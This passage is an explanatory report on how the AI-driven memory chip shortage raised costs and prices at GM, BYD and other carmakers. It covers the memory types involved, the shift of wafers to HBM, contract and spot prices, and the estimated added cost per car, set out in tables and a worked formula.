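# The AI memory shortage and car prices at GM and BYD

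## What happened at GM and BYD, and which chips are involved?

The AI memory shortage began in 2025 as chip makers shifted more production to data centers for artificial intelligence (AI), and computer memory prices rose steeply. Cars also need memory for their screens, cameras and driver-assistance systems, and during 2026 carmakers began to report paying more for it.

On General Motors' (GM) quarterly earnings call on July 21, 2026, chief financial officer Paul Jacobson told analysts that the US carmaker still expected $1.5 billion to $2 billion of extra costs for the year from commodities, transport and DRAM, the working memory of a computer (transcript in Benzinga, *General Motors Reports Q2 2026 Results*, 2026). BYD, the Chinese maker of electric and hybrid cars, had already raised the price of God's Eye B, an optional driver-assistance package, from 9,900 to 12,000 yuan on May 1, citing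 the price of memory.

Both announcements were about three months old by then. On April 28, GM had raised its cost estimate to as much as $2 billion, according to Bloomberg's *GM Warns ‘Across the Board’ Inflation to Put a Damper on Profit* (2026). BYD announced its price increase the same day, according to Caixin's *BYD Hikes Price of Driver-Assistance System as Memory Chip Costs Surge* (2026). The companies had acted separately, and few readers would have connected the two announcements.

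### The July report and its copies

Nikkei Asia, a Japanese-owned business publication, made the connection in a July 23 report about carmakers under pressure to raise prices. Seo (2026) summarized it the same day for South Korea's Financial News in *Automakers say new car prices are likely to rise*. The report cited GM's forecast and BYD's option price alongside an estimate from the bank Morgan Stanley that DRAM cost about six times as much as a year earlier. It also said that Hyundai Mobis, the Hyundai group's parts arm, had proposed to 23 South Korean companies that they cooperate on making car chips domestically.

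Other outlets then repeated the story, so someone who saw four or five such headlines that week had mostly seen one report several times. Tom's Hardware's *AI memory shortage is now increasing the price of cars* repeated it on July 23 for PC builders, who had been paying more for memory for months. Carscoops' *GM Now Expects New Car Prices To Rise This Year* drew on the same report. Car Dealership Guy, a news service for US dealers, took BYD's explanation from the technology site Gizmodo, which had taken it from Nikkei.

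Seo and Carscoops made small errors in reporting GM's call. Seo dated it to July 22, but GM (2026) had scheduled it for July 21. Both wrote that GM expected its North American prices to rise by 0.3% in 2026, but Jacobson said "around 0.5%" on the call, as Car Dealership Guy correctly reported.

The main events of the year ran as follows:

- January 20: Analysts at the bank UBS warned that memory costs had more than doubled and that shortages could disrupt car production from the second quarter, according to Cryptopolitan's *The rush to build AI data centers* (2026), which was relaying Bloomberg.
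- March: The Chinese carmaker Chery added 5,000 yuan to the price of a high-specification Exeed ET5. Gasgoo's *An AI-Triggered Vehicle Price Storm Is Coming* (2026) counted this among the first increases in China that it traced to memory chips.
- April 28: GM raised its cost estimate, and BYD announced the new price of God's Eye B.
- May 1: BYD's new price took effect. Buyers who paid a deposit by the end of April kept the old one, as the car-news site AUTOUA (2026) reported.
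- By June: US trade groups for carmakers, retailers and medical-device makers had written to the Treasury and Commerce departments about "an urgent imbalance in the market for memory chips", a letter covered for Reuters by Shepardson, in *Automakers, retailers warn memory chip shortage impacting prices*.
- Early July: GM agreed a longer-term supply of memory and storage with Micron, the US memory maker, as reported by Mishra (2026), in *GM signs automotive chip supply agreement with Micron*. Ford signed with Micron in the same month.
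- July 21: GM repeated its forecast on the earnings call.
- July 23: Nikkei Asia published its report.
- October 20: GM put the year's extra cost at about $2 billion, the top of its earlier range, according to EconoTimes' *GM Expects $2 Billion in Commodity Inflation* (2026). Its shares fell that day after it pointed to higher commodity costs and lower truck sales in the months ahead, as told in KSL's *GM shares sink as automaker signals rising cost pressures*.
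- November 16: Yicai Global's *Rising Memory, Chip Prices Eat Into China's Auto Industry Profits* (2026) quoted Wu Yongqiao, who runs the intelligent-driving business in China of the German parts maker Bosch. Wu said that dearer memory had added about €2 billion to the group's costs worldwide.

### The chips

A computer, including one in a car, needs memory both to hold the data it is working on and to keep other data while the power is off.

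DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) does the first job. It is fast but loses its contents when the power goes off. It is called "dynamic" because each bit is a tiny electric charge that leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the chip has to keep refreshing it. All About Industries compares the DRAM in a car to the RAM in a laptop. Cars mostly use a low-power version called LPDDR, followed by a number for the generation. In June 2026 the most common kinds in cars were still LPDDR4 and its close relative LPDDR4X, according to Gasgoo's *Rising memory chip prices keep automakers under pressure for another year*. New models are moving to LPDDR5. Of the memory types, DRAM is the one whose price rise matters most for GM and BYD, and the only one GM names in its cost forecast.

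NAND flash does the second job. It keeps its contents without power, and it is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per gigabyte. In a car, it stores maps, entertainment, software and the logs the vehicle's systems write as it drives. Its price has also risen steeply.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips joined by thousands of tiny vertical wires, as Consumer Reports' *Why Are Prices for Cars and Tech Suddenly Spiking?* explains, and it can feed data to an AI processor far faster than ordinary DRAM can. All About Industries reports that some premium cars have begun to use HBM to run larger AI models on board. HBM affects nearly every other car only indirectly, because making it uses up silicon wafers that could otherwise become ordinary DRAM.

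Automotive-grade memory is DRAM or flash that has passed tests for the heat, cold, vibration and long service life of a car. Tom's Hardware says this testing takes months or years, and Seo says safety validation alone takes two to three years. A carmaker that runs short therefore can't substitute chips meant for phones, and it can't switch suppliers in the middle of a model's life without repeating much of the testing.

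### Where a car uses memory

Bouchaud and S (2025), analysts at the car-industry research firm S&P Global Mobility, write that cars use DRAM in the cockpit and in the systems for driver assistance and automated driving. These parts do the most computing. In a briefing for dealers, S&P Global (2026) also listed electric-car systems.

Driver assistance systems steer, brake or change lanes under the driver's supervision. They must immediately process a continuous stream of data from cameras, radar and sometimes lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance. DRAM holds that data and the software that interprets it. How much DRAM a system needs depends heavily on what it can do. God's Eye B can navigate complicated city streets, which Caixin notes takes more computing power and memory than driving only on highways.

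The cockpit uses DRAM for the instrument display behind the steering wheel, the central screen and the voice assistant. In a May update on the shortage, S&P Global (2026) said the cockpit features that use the most DRAM are large displays, advanced graphics and generative-AI assistants. China Daily (2026) attributed the growing need for memory in Chinese cars to the spread of cockpit and driver-assistance functions.

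Connectivity takes up less of a car's memory. A connected car downloads maps and software updates over the mobile network, using DRAM to handle the download and flash to store the result. Bouchaud and S list these over-the-air updates among the reasons expensive cars need more DRAM.

Tom's Hardware, citing a British manufacturer, reports that cars typically use 4 to 16 gigabytes of memory for infotainment and 8 to 32 for driver assistance and safety. Some newer cars do most of this work on one central computer, which needs 16 to 64 gigabytes or more.

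Some published figures are much larger, usually because they measure something else. Micron has said that the average car had 90 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and would have 278 in 2026, but those totals combine DRAM and NAND flash. Car Dealership Guy, also citing Micron, puts the DRAM in an average vehicle at about 16 gigabytes. If that figure and the 278-gigabyte total describe roughly the same car, DRAM makes up only about 6% of its memory. Because a gigabyte of DRAM costs far more than a gigabyte of flash, the combined total is a poor guide to what a carmaker pays for memory.

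### Contract prices and spot prices

Memory chips have a contract price and a spot price. The contract price is what a buyer and a chip maker agree on for a set period, which may be a quarter or several years. The spot price is what a buyer pays on the open market for chips it wants now.

A carmaker with a contract pays the old price until the contract runs out and then faces the whole increase at once, while one without a contract pays more straight away. Small and mid-sized Chinese carmakers often have no contract, according to 张 (2026), in *存储芯片涨价冲击汽车业，车企如何破局*, a Chinese report on how the industry is coping. Their orders are small, so chip makers serve them last and they end up buying at high spot prices. Price increases often take longer to reach carmakers because many don't buy the chips themselves. A Tier-1 supplier (a company such as Bosch or Denso that sells finished electronic units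 directly to carmakers) buys the memory, and the carmaker pays more only once the supplier has negotiated a higher price for the unit.

This helps explain why published figures for memory prices differ so much. TrendForce, which tracks chip prices, found that contract prices for general-purpose DRAM rose by as much as 98% in the first quarter of 2026. It forecast a further rise of 58% to 63% in the second quarter, which would roughly triple the price in six months. For automotive LPDDR4, S&P Global found a rise of about 70% in the year to January 2026. Zhang Xinghai, chairman of the Chinese carmaker Seres, said in June that the price of automotive memory had recently risen fivefold, and in July Morgan Stanley estimated a sixfold rise for DRAM. These figures cover different products and dates, and Seo's summary doesn't specify whether the last two are for contract or spot prices. None of them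 can be used as an estimate of what GM or BYD actually paid.

### A cost, an average price and the price of an option

The July articles also ran together three quantities that a car buyer would want to keep apart.

GM's $1.5 billion to $2 billion is a cost that it expects to pay suppliers and shippers. The figure combines commodities, logistics and DRAM, and GM hasn't published memory's share. A higher cost doesn't have to raise car prices, since a carmaker can keep its prices the same and earn less on each car.

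The rise of about 0.5% is a change in average prices. GM's measure, which it calls North American pricing, compares what GM gets for its vehicles, after discounts and other incentives, with what it got the year before. It can rise for reasons unrelated to chips. On the call, Jacobson linked the year's gain to price increases GM had already made for its 2026 models.

BYD's 20% increase applies only to the price of an option, God's Eye B, and only on some models. It adds 2,100 yuan for customers who order the option. 张 gives the average retail price of an electric or plug-in hybrid car in China as 154,000 yuan in October 2026, so the increase is about 1.4% of the price of an average car.

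Tom's Hardware wrote that both companies were raising their prices "precisely for this reason", meaning the shortage, but only BYD had announced a price increase and given memory as the reason. It also wrote that GM had earlier projected flat or slightly lower "vehicle costs", when GM's forecast was for prices.

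## Why did AI data centers leave less memory for cars?

The same few companies make memory for data centers and cars, using the same kind of silicon wafer. They can't add many wafers quickly because a new memory factory takes years to build. As AI companies ordered more memory from 2025 on, the memory makers filled those orders largely with wafers that would otherwise have become memory for phones, PCs and cars.

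### How AI servers use up wafers

AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), and each GPU comes with several stacks of HBM. S&P Global cites a 2024 Morgan Stanley estimate that HBM accounts for up to 40% of the cost of a GPU's parts. The amount of silicon HBM uses matters more to carmakers than its cost. A gigabyte of HBM needs several times the wafer area of a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, partly because the vertical wires take up room on each chip and partly because one faulty chip can ruin a whole stack.

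According to Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025), the ratio is three to one against DDR5, the standard memory in current PCs and servers, and it rises with each generation of HBM. S&P Global (2026) reported that by June 2026 Micron put the ratio at more than three to one. TrendForce (2025) puts it at four to one.

Suppose a factory runs 100 wafers of ordinary DRAM and switches 10 of them to HBM. If HBM takes three times as much wafer per gigabyte, those 10 wafers now hold only as many gigabytes as 3.3 did before. The factory makes 10% less ordinary DRAM and almost 7% less memory in all from the same number of wafers. This is how automotive memory can become scarcer even while total wafer output grows, as S&P Global observed in April.

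The makers had a financial reason to switch. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM sold for more than four times as much per bit as DDR5, according to TrendForce (2025). Even though a wafer yields only a third as many bits of HBM, it therefore brought in at least a third more money than a wafer of DDR5.

Demand for ordinary server memory then reduced supply further. According to Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026), which draws on TrendForce's analysis of late 2025, cloud companies were moving from training AI models to running them for customers. For this they also bought general-purpose servers, which use ordinary DRAM. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, have added to the demand because they rely more on standard processors and DDR5. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*, which draws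 on the research firm Counterpoint, HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because sales of conventional memory grew even faster.

The price gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM has also narrowed. In late October a Counterpoint analyst put ordinary DRAM at about $2 per gigabit (an eighth of a gigabyte), with the newest HBM heading toward $4. If a wafer yields three times as many gigabits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, then at those prices it would bring in about 50% more revenue as ordinary DRAM, before production costs. The usual explanation, that memory makers moved wafers to HBM, therefore fits the start of the shortage better than its later months. Carmakers have benefited little from the narrower gap because cloud companies want ordinary DRAM too.

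Companies building AI data centers also want the low-power memory that cars use. Micron now sells server modules of low-power DRAM that use a third as much electricity as standard modules. It says a single rack of servers can hold more than 50 terabytes of this memory. At an average of 16 gigabytes per car, that is enough for about 3,000 cars.

### Three makers and the customers they chose

Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had 87% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (37.8%, 28.7% and 20.6% respectively), according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Their share of automotive DRAM is almost the same, at 88% in the estimate by Bouchaud and S. A carmaker that can't get chips from one of the three can try the other two, but they supply the same cloud companies. Smaller makers of older types of DRAM have picked up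 some of the business. Revenue at Nanya, a Taiwanese maker, rose 60% that quarter, but only to $4.2 billion in a market of more than $192 billion.

The three makers had too much capacity in 2023 and lost heavily, which S&P Global says made them cautious about investing just as data-center demand took off. Bouchaud and S write that investment has since surged, but the new factories are taking years. In December 2025 Micron raised its planned spending for the fiscal year from $18 billion to about $20 billion, but told investors that it still couldn't meet demand in any of its markets. It expected the industry to ship only about 20% more DRAM in 2026.

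Memory chips were scarce, so their makers favored the customers who paid most and ordered most. At Micron, for example, the cloud unit had a gross margin of 66% in the quarter that ended in November 2025, against 45% for the unit that sells to carmakers and other equipment makers. The 45% margin was up 14 percentage points from three months earlier, mainly because of higher prices, so these customers were already paying much more to keep their supply.

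Few buyers can match the cloud companies' budgets. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated in August that DRAM and flash account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending this year, and that their total capital spending has nearly doubled since 2025.

These companies have also reserved supply in advance, often for three to five years. On December 3, the research firm IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take up about half of the available DRAM and flash capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) gives a higher figure, with long-term deals covering up to 70% of the big makers' capacity. Neither figure measures AI demand alone, because carmakers have signed supply agreements too.

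A buyer without a long-term agreement has to compete for the remaining supply, which may be shrinking. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who said in October that supply from the leading makers would fall by 30% to 50% for the next two to three quarters. TrendForce, however, expected total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. Both forecasts can be right only if Han's sources meant the supply left for buyers without long-term agreements, a group that would include many of the smaller Chinese carmakers.

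### Why cars are exposed

Most cars still use DDR4 memory or its low-power variants, which memory makers are phasing out. Bouchaud and S reported in late 2025 that the phase-out had already caused panic among carmakers and their suppliers. The memory makers had said they would discontinue only the consumer versions at first, and S&P expected them to keep making the automotive versions until about the end of 2027.

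By August 2026, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron still had no common schedule for how long they would make older memory chips for cars, according to Counterpoint Research's *Memory Crisis in the Automotive Industry* (2026). Samsung had stopped taking orders for the phone version of LPDDR4 in April and would reportedly make the automotive version until early 2027, perhaps longer. SK Hynix had extended DDR4 production through 2026 but hadn't said what it would do for carmakers after that. Only Micron had publicly committed to continuing. Carmakers can't plan around commitments that last only a few quarters, because a car takes years to develop and then stays in production for years more.

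Moving to LPDDR5 solves the problem of older memory being retired, but it puts the carmaker in more direct competition with AI companies. Counterpoint notes that data centers get priority on the newer production lines. TrendForce's *Chinese EV Makers Reportedly Hike Prices by Up to RMB 6,000* cites a report in China Automotive News, a trade paper, that the three memory makers have given AI servers more than 80% of their advanced capacity. That figure applies only to the newest lines.

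Certification makes it hard for carmakers to switch memory suppliers. The same trade paper says certifying automotive-grade memory takes 18 to 24 months, somewhat less than the two to three years Seo gives for safety validation. Even on the shorter estimate, a carmaker that began to switch in autumn 2025, when S&P first warned of a shortage, would finish between spring and autumn 2027.

### How much of the world's DRAM do cars use?

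In the most quoted estimate, the consulting firm AlixPartners puts AI's share of DRAM demand at 32% in 2025 and forecasts 48% by 2028, while cars make up about 10% (reported by Seo).

AI's share of DRAM output is uncertain. Taiwan's Commercial Times, as cited by TrendForce in December 2025, expected it to be nearly 20% in 2026, well below AlixPartners' figure for 2025. Part of the gap may come from different definitions, since a general-purpose server that runs AI agents can be counted as AI or as ordinary computing. The Taiwanese estimate also came before most of this year's surge in orders for such servers.

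The figure for cars looks too high. Micron says it leads the market in automotive memory, but its automotive and embedded unit brought in only 13% of its revenue in late 2025, and that unit also serves industrial customers and sells flash. The share for cars across the industry should be lower than that.

A rough calculation also suggests that cars use a small share of the world's DRAM. The world builds around 90 million vehicles a year. At 16 gigabytes each, they would need about 1.4 billion gigabytes, or 3.6% of the 40 billion that the Commercial Times expected the industry to be able to make in 2026. The share by value is lower. Huatai Securities, a Chinese broker quoted by Seo, estimated that in November 2025 a Japanese car contained roughly $30 of memory and a Chinese car over $70. If every vehicle built in the second half of 2025 had contained between $30 and $70 of memory, that memory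 would have been worth 1% to 3% of the roughly $95 billion that DRAM makers took in during that period. AlixPartners may be counting something broader, but a share of 2% to 4% seems more likely than 10%.

A chip maker could lose all its automotive customers and replace them with cloud orders, so carmakers have little bargaining power. But carmakers don't need many wafers, and memory is a small part of the cost of building a car, so they can afford to outbid a maker of cheap phones. Bouchaud and S predicted that carmakers would get the volume they needed in 2026 and 2027 if they paid as much as chip makers could earn by using the wafers for other customers.

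As of July, the shortage had affected big carmakers mainly by raising memory prices. In Carscoops' *AI Is Eating All The Chips Your Next Car Needs*, published that month, Stellantis and BMW both said the shortage hadn't led them to change production.

### What DRAM has cost since late 2025

DRAM prices were rising before carmakers noticed. DRAM cost 171.8% more in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site.

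The contract prices of two standard chips are the best guide to general DRAM prices since then. TechRadar has figures for a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip up to September 2026, and *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, has the October price. 财联社's *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026) covers an 8-gigabit DDR4 chip, using data from TrendForce's price service. Only scattered figures are available for automotive-grade memory. The closest substitute is the phone version of LPDDR4X, a type of memory that cars also use. TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026) covers it.

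| Memory | Period | Price or change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General DRAM, spot | September 2025 to January 2026 | up about 450% | Kearney, in Carscoops |
| General DRAM, DDR5 chip, contract | October 2025 to September 2026 | $8.70 to $48 | TechRadar |
| General DRAM, DDR5 chip, contract | October 2026 | about $52 | 东方财富网 |
| General DRAM, DDR4 chip, contract | September to October 2026 | $26 to $27.50 | 财联社 |
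| General DRAM, type not given | year to July 2026 | about sixfold | Morgan Stanley, in Seo |
| Phone LPDDR4X, contract | second quarter of 2026, on the first | up at least 70–75% | TrendForce |
| Automotive LPDDR4 | year to January 2026 | up about 70% | S&P Global |
| Automotive-grade memory | three months to about May 2026 | up about 180% | CCTV, via TrendForce |
| Automotive memory, type not given | "recently", as of June 2026 | fivefold | Zhang Xinghai, in Seo |

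The steepest part of the rise in memory prices is over. Contract prices rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026, well above TrendForce's forecast, and 40% in the third, according to 金融界's *DRAM涨价踩刹车！Q4涨幅从80%骤降至20%* (2026). For the fourth quarter, TrendForce expected increases of 10% to 15% for conventional DRAM and 15% to 20% for flash, as reported in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). TrendForce said the rise was slowing because long-term agreements now cap the price of nearly half the volume customers buy, and because PC and phone makers can't absorb much higher prices. Prices were still setting records in October, and TrendForce expected them to be slightly higher in November.

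News stories about cars have cited three figures: sixfold in a year, fivefold, and 180% in three months. These can mostly be reconciled.

Morgan Stanley's sixfold price rise is for DRAM in general, though Seo's opening paragraph reads as if it were for automotive DRAM. The figure is believable for general DRAM because the price of the DDR5 chip also rose about sixfold, from $8.70 in October 2025 to about $52 a year later, though those two prices come from different reports.

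The other two figures are for automotive memory and may describe the same rise. S&P Global's 70% increase took the price to 1.7 times its January 2025 level. A further 180% rise, the figure from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, would take it to nearly 4.8 times that level, close to the fivefold increase that Zhang, the Seres chairman, spoke of in June. This calculation holds only if CCTV's three months came after January and Zhang was comparing with early 2025, and neither named a type of chip. S&P's figure is the most reliable because it is the only one of the three with both a product and exact dates, but it stops before the worst of the increase.

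Automotive memory prices also rose later than spot DRAM prices. Spot DRAM had risen about 450% in the four months to January, while automotive LPDDR4 had risen about 70% in a year. If Zhang's figure is roughly right, automotive memory had closed most of that gap by the summer.

Older memory is no longer cheaper. In October, the DDR4 chip cost about $3.40 per gigabit and the newer DDR5 chip about $3.25. A carmaker that kept an old design to save money may now be paying more per gigabit for slower memory.

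### What else pushed prices up?

The memory industry has always gone through booms and busts. Makers expand when prices are high, end up with too many chips, and cut back when prices collapse. Some recovery from the losses of 2023 would have come even without AI. Those losses also made makers cautious, which helps explain why supply was so tight.

But this boom is much bigger than the last one. Counterpoint put the average price of DRAM in the third quarter of 2026 at $1.90 per gigabit, compared with a peak of about $1 for server modules in 2018, although the two measures aren't exactly comparable. DRAM revenue in the quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments had grown by only about 4%. If both figures cover the same twelve months, the average price was about four and a half times what it had been a year earlier.

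IDC also expects shipments of phones and PCs, two of the memory industry's traditional markets, to each fall by about 14% in 2026. High memory prices are one reason for the decline. In an earlier cycle, a drop this large would have brought those prices down, but this time data centers have bought the memory that phone and PC makers gave up.

Stockpiling made the shortage worse for a while. Bouchaud and S warned in December 2025 that panic buying was depleting stocks and could create an artificial shortage. Phone makers seem to have done some of this buying, so it probably contributed to the jump in prices in the spring. In August, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) said that they had largely finished restocking and forecast that price rises for phone DRAM would slow to between 8% and 13% that quarter. But stockpiling can't explain why prices kept rising into the autumn.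 By late October, chip makers had only two to four weeks of stock, according to 金融界, and were still limiting shipments.

Cars also need more memory than they used to. China Automotive News says that a car with basic driver assistance can manage with 8 gigabytes, while one that steers itself through city streets and runs a large AI model on board can need over 300. The larger figure may well include storage, since it is close to Micron's totals for DRAM and flash combined. Carmakers that add such features are more vulnerable to high memory prices, especially Tesla and the Chinese electric-car start-ups, which S&P Global ranks among the heaviest users of DRAM per vehicle.

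The growing use of memory in cars has had much less effect on memory prices. If cars take 3.6% of the world's DRAM, doubling the memory in every new car would raise total demand by only 3.6%. S&P Global also attributes the shortage to data centers: "Automotive demand didn't suddenly spike. Data‑center demand did".

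## How much does dearer memory add to the cost of a car?

Higher memory prices probably add $100 to $300 to the cost of building an ordinary new car, and $400 to $600 for a car that can steer itself through city traffic. The increase may be well above $600 for a few flagship electric models. These are estimates, because carmakers don't publish what they pay for memory. Other published figures run as high as $3,000, mostly because they cover more than memory.

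### How much memory is in a car?

The figure of 16 gigabytes of DRAM for an average car comes from Micron's *Fiscal Q2 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (March 2026). It is a better guide than the company's much larger 2023 figures, which included flash and were partly a forecast. The average car Micron describes has less than Level 2 driver assistance, so it can't steer and control its speed at the same time. A Level 4 car, which drives itself within a set area without supervision, needs over 300 gigabytes.

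The Chinese trade paper that put cars with city driver assistance at over 300 gigabytes was probably repeating this Level 4 number. Gasgoo puts current flagship models at 64 to 128 gigabytes, other cars with advanced electronics at 16 to 32, and traditional cars at only a few gigabytes.

On its June earnings call, Micron (2026) said that cars at "Level 2+" and above have more than five times the memory and storage of an average vehicle. Level 2+ is a loose industry term for the more capable kinds of supervised driver assistance. Micron expected these cars to more than double their share of the market this year, to over 20%. It was presumably comparing them with an ordinary car that lacks such a system, because if "average" meant the mean of all new cars, a fifth of the cars would account for all the memory and leave none for the rest.

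If that ordinary car has 16 gigabytes of DRAM and a fifth of new cars have 80, the mean is about 29 gigabytes. That is probably too high, because the five-to-one ratio used to get 80 includes flash, but the true mean may well be above 16. Cars would then use a somewhat larger share of the world's DRAM than the 3.6% calculated earlier.

Driver assistance accounts for much of the difference in memory between cars. The Investor's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron race to dominate automotive memory* cites analysts who say the infotainment system in Mercedes-Benz's MB.OS software platform uses 4 to 12 gigabytes of DRAM and the cockpit computer in BMW's new iX3 electric SUV uses 16 to 24. Premium cars that add a self-driving computer can have close to 70 gigabytes. In such a car, the driving computer may need about twice as much memory as the dashboard.

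Chen Hongyan, an analyst at TrendForce, told Zhang that high-end cars need so much memory because they rely heavily on lidar, high-resolution cameras and radar. An engineer at a Chinese supplier told Gasgoo that a better-designed AI model could run in 32 gigabytes instead of 64. Counterpoint Research lists driving chips from the Chinese carmakers XPeng and Li Auto that each work with four 16-gigabyte blocks of memory. A car with two such chips would have 128 gigabytes, the top of Gasgoo's range for flagships.

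Whether a car runs on petrol or electricity matters much less. Bouchaud and S see memory needs growing in both kinds of car, with premium models ahead.

### Published estimates of the cost

In the best-known estimate, the UBS analysts who warned in January of disrupted production put the cost of the DRAM in a car at $25 to $150, and higher in premium models, according to Deep News' *Is a "DRAM Storm" Brewing for the Auto Industry?*. CarBuzz's *Unpopular Tech Trend May Wreak Havoc On Car Production* (2026) gave the same range but left out the exception for premium models, which makes $150 look like a maximum. A month before UBS, Bouchaud and S&P had put the average at about $24 in the smallest cars and more than $150 in premium cars with advanced cockpits and automated driving. The two ranges are so close that UBS probably took its figures from S&P, so they shouldn't count as independent estimates.

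The comparison of Japanese and Chinese cars comes from a Chinese broker. Carscoops identifies the broker as Huayuan Securities, but Seo's summary of the same Nikkei report calls it Huatai. Neither article makes clear whether the broker counted flash as well as DRAM.

Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service, reported three other estimates, two in February and one in March. The table converts yuan at about 7 to the dollar.

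| Estimate by | Date | What it covers | Amount per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global Mobility, in Bouchaud and S | 2025 | Total DRAM, smallest cars | about $24 |
| S&P Global Mobility, in Bouchaud and S | 2025 | Total DRAM, premium cars | over $150 |
| Huayuan Securities, in Carscoops | November 2025 | Total memory, Japanese cars | about $30 |
| Huayuan Securities, in Carscoops | November 2025 | Total memory, Chinese-built cars | over $70 |
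| UBS, in Deep News | January 2026 | Total DRAM, most cars | $25–150 |
| Internet Info Agency | February 2026 | Total memory, mid- to high-end cars | $90–220 |
| Internet Info Agency | February 2026 | Increase, DRAM only | $115–215 |
| Internet Info Agency | March 2026 | Increase, all memory, electric and hybrid cars | $140–430 |
| Carmaker employee, in 张 | May 2026 | Increase, memory and other materials, high-end electric cars | over $430 |
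| Deutsche Bank, in Gasgoo | by June 2026 | Increase in selling price, ordinary cars | $150–300 |
| Deutsche Bank, in Gasgoo | by June 2026 | Increase in selling price, high-end automated cars | $400–600 |
| Omdia, in Consumer Reports | mid-2026 | Total memory | $100–300 |

Some of these estimates leave out the price rises of the spring, when automotive memory seems to have gone up fastest. Gasgoo wrote in June that the cost of memory for a mid- to high-end car had risen from between $40 and $90 to between $90 and $220, and had passed $500 in the most advanced models. But Internet Info Agency had already published the $90 to $220 range and the $500 figure on February 3.

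The February report's figures are also hard to reconcile. If the total rose from Gasgoo's $40–90 to $90–220, the increase was roughly $50 to $130, but the same report gives an increase of $115 to $215 for DRAM alone. The higher range probably applies to better-equipped cars, or to carmakers that paid spot prices.

### A worked example

A simple formula makes it easier to compare the estimates:

**added cost = old memory cost × (price multiple − 1) × share of purchases at the new price**

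The price multiple is the new price divided by the old one. The formula subtracts one because the carmaker was already paying the old price. The last term is the share of memory bought at the new price, since some contracts may still be at the old one. For example, if a car had $70 of memory at the old price, prices rose to six times their old level and the carmaker bought half its memory at the new price, the added cost would be $70 × 5 × 0.5, or $175.

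The next table applies the formula to three cars whose memory cost $30, $70 and $150 at the old price. The first percentage column uses a car price of $22,000, roughly the average for an electric or plug-in hybrid car in China in October. The second uses $50,000, close to the average for a new car in the United States. The low end of each range assumes that half of the memory is bought at the new price, and the high end assumes that all of it is.

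| Old memory cost | Price multiple | Added cost, half at new price | Added cost, all at new price | Share of a $22,000 car | Share of a $50,000 car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | 2 | $15 | $30 | 0.07–0.14% | 0.03–0.06% |
| $30 | 6 | $75 | $150 | 0.3–0.7% | 0.15–0.3% |
| $70 | 2 | $35 | $70 | 0.16–0.32% | 0.07–0.14% |
| $70 | 6 | $175 | $350 | 0.8–1.6% | 0.35–0.7% |
| $150 | 2 | $75 | $150 | 0.3–0.7% | 0.15–0.3% |
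| $150 | 6 | $375 | $750 | 1.7–3.4% | 0.75–1.5% |

The largest increase in the table is 3.4% of the price of an average Chinese electric or hybrid car, and a car with $150 of memory would usually cost more than the average. Counterpoint Research similarly concluded in August that even a 300% rise in the cost of DRAM would not hugely affect the cost of a whole car, because memory is a small part of a car's parts cost, although it is the largest item in a smartphone's.

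A doubling of prices fits the start of the year, when some in the industry already acknowledged increases of more than 100% (Carrier Management, 2026). The sixfold rise is for DRAM in general, and automotive memory was probably closer to five times its old price by the summer.

The Investor, citing Reuters and S&P data, reports a much smaller rise for automotive DRAM, about 70% since December. This appears to be a misreporting of S&P Global's figure for the year to January, which leaves out the following spring and summer.

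It is harder to establish how much memory carmakers buy at the new price. An employee of a leading Chinese carmaker told Gasgoo that the carmaker fixed the price and volume when it ordered, sometimes for hundreds of thousands of units. The employee said a supplier that then raised the price would breach the contract.

Micron's results suggest that many of its customers had no such protection. In the quarter reported in March, its automotive and embedded unit shipped less memory than in the previous quarter but earned 57% more revenue, so its average price must have risen by more than 57% in three months. Across the company, DRAM prices rose by about 65% and flash prices by nearly 80%. The unit's revenue rose from $2.7 billion to $4.6 billion the following quarter. Some of this growth came from industrial customers, who may have weaker contracts than carmakers, and a shift toward more expensive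 products may have helped. But the unit's average price could hardly have risen so fast if half its customers had still been paying the old price.

A new contract doesn't bring back the old price of memory. The largest of Micron's new multi-year agreements cap prices at about their level in the second quarter of 2026, when much of the increase had already happened.

A reasonable central guess is that memory rises to five times its earlier price and that three-quarters of purchases are exposed to the increase. That adds $90 to the cost of a car with $30 of memory, $210 to one with $70 and $450 to one with $150. The last two results fall inside Deutsche Bank's ranges for ordinary and high-end cars, respectively. This is only rough support, because Deutsche Bank was estimating the effect on selling prices, and a carmaker may raise prices by more or less than its added cost.

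The old cost and the price multiple also need to start from the same date. The broker's $70 figure is for November 2025, when automotive memory prices were already rising. If the same memory had cost $50 a year earlier, a fivefold rise from that date would add $200 at full exposure. Applying the same multiple to $70 would give $280.

The formula also assumes that the amount of memory stays the same. If a carmaker replaces the car that has $70 of memory with a model that has twice as much, just as memory prices rise fivefold, its memory bill per car goes from $70 to $700. Most of the increase comes from the shortage, since the larger memory would have cost only $140 at the old price, but the carmaker could have avoided half of the new bill by keeping the old design. Estimates that compare different years mix the two effects. Omdia's Edward Wilford told Consumer Reports that memory cost $50–100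 per vehicle five years ago and $100–300 today, an increase that reflects both higher prices and more memory per car.

### Why the estimates differ so much

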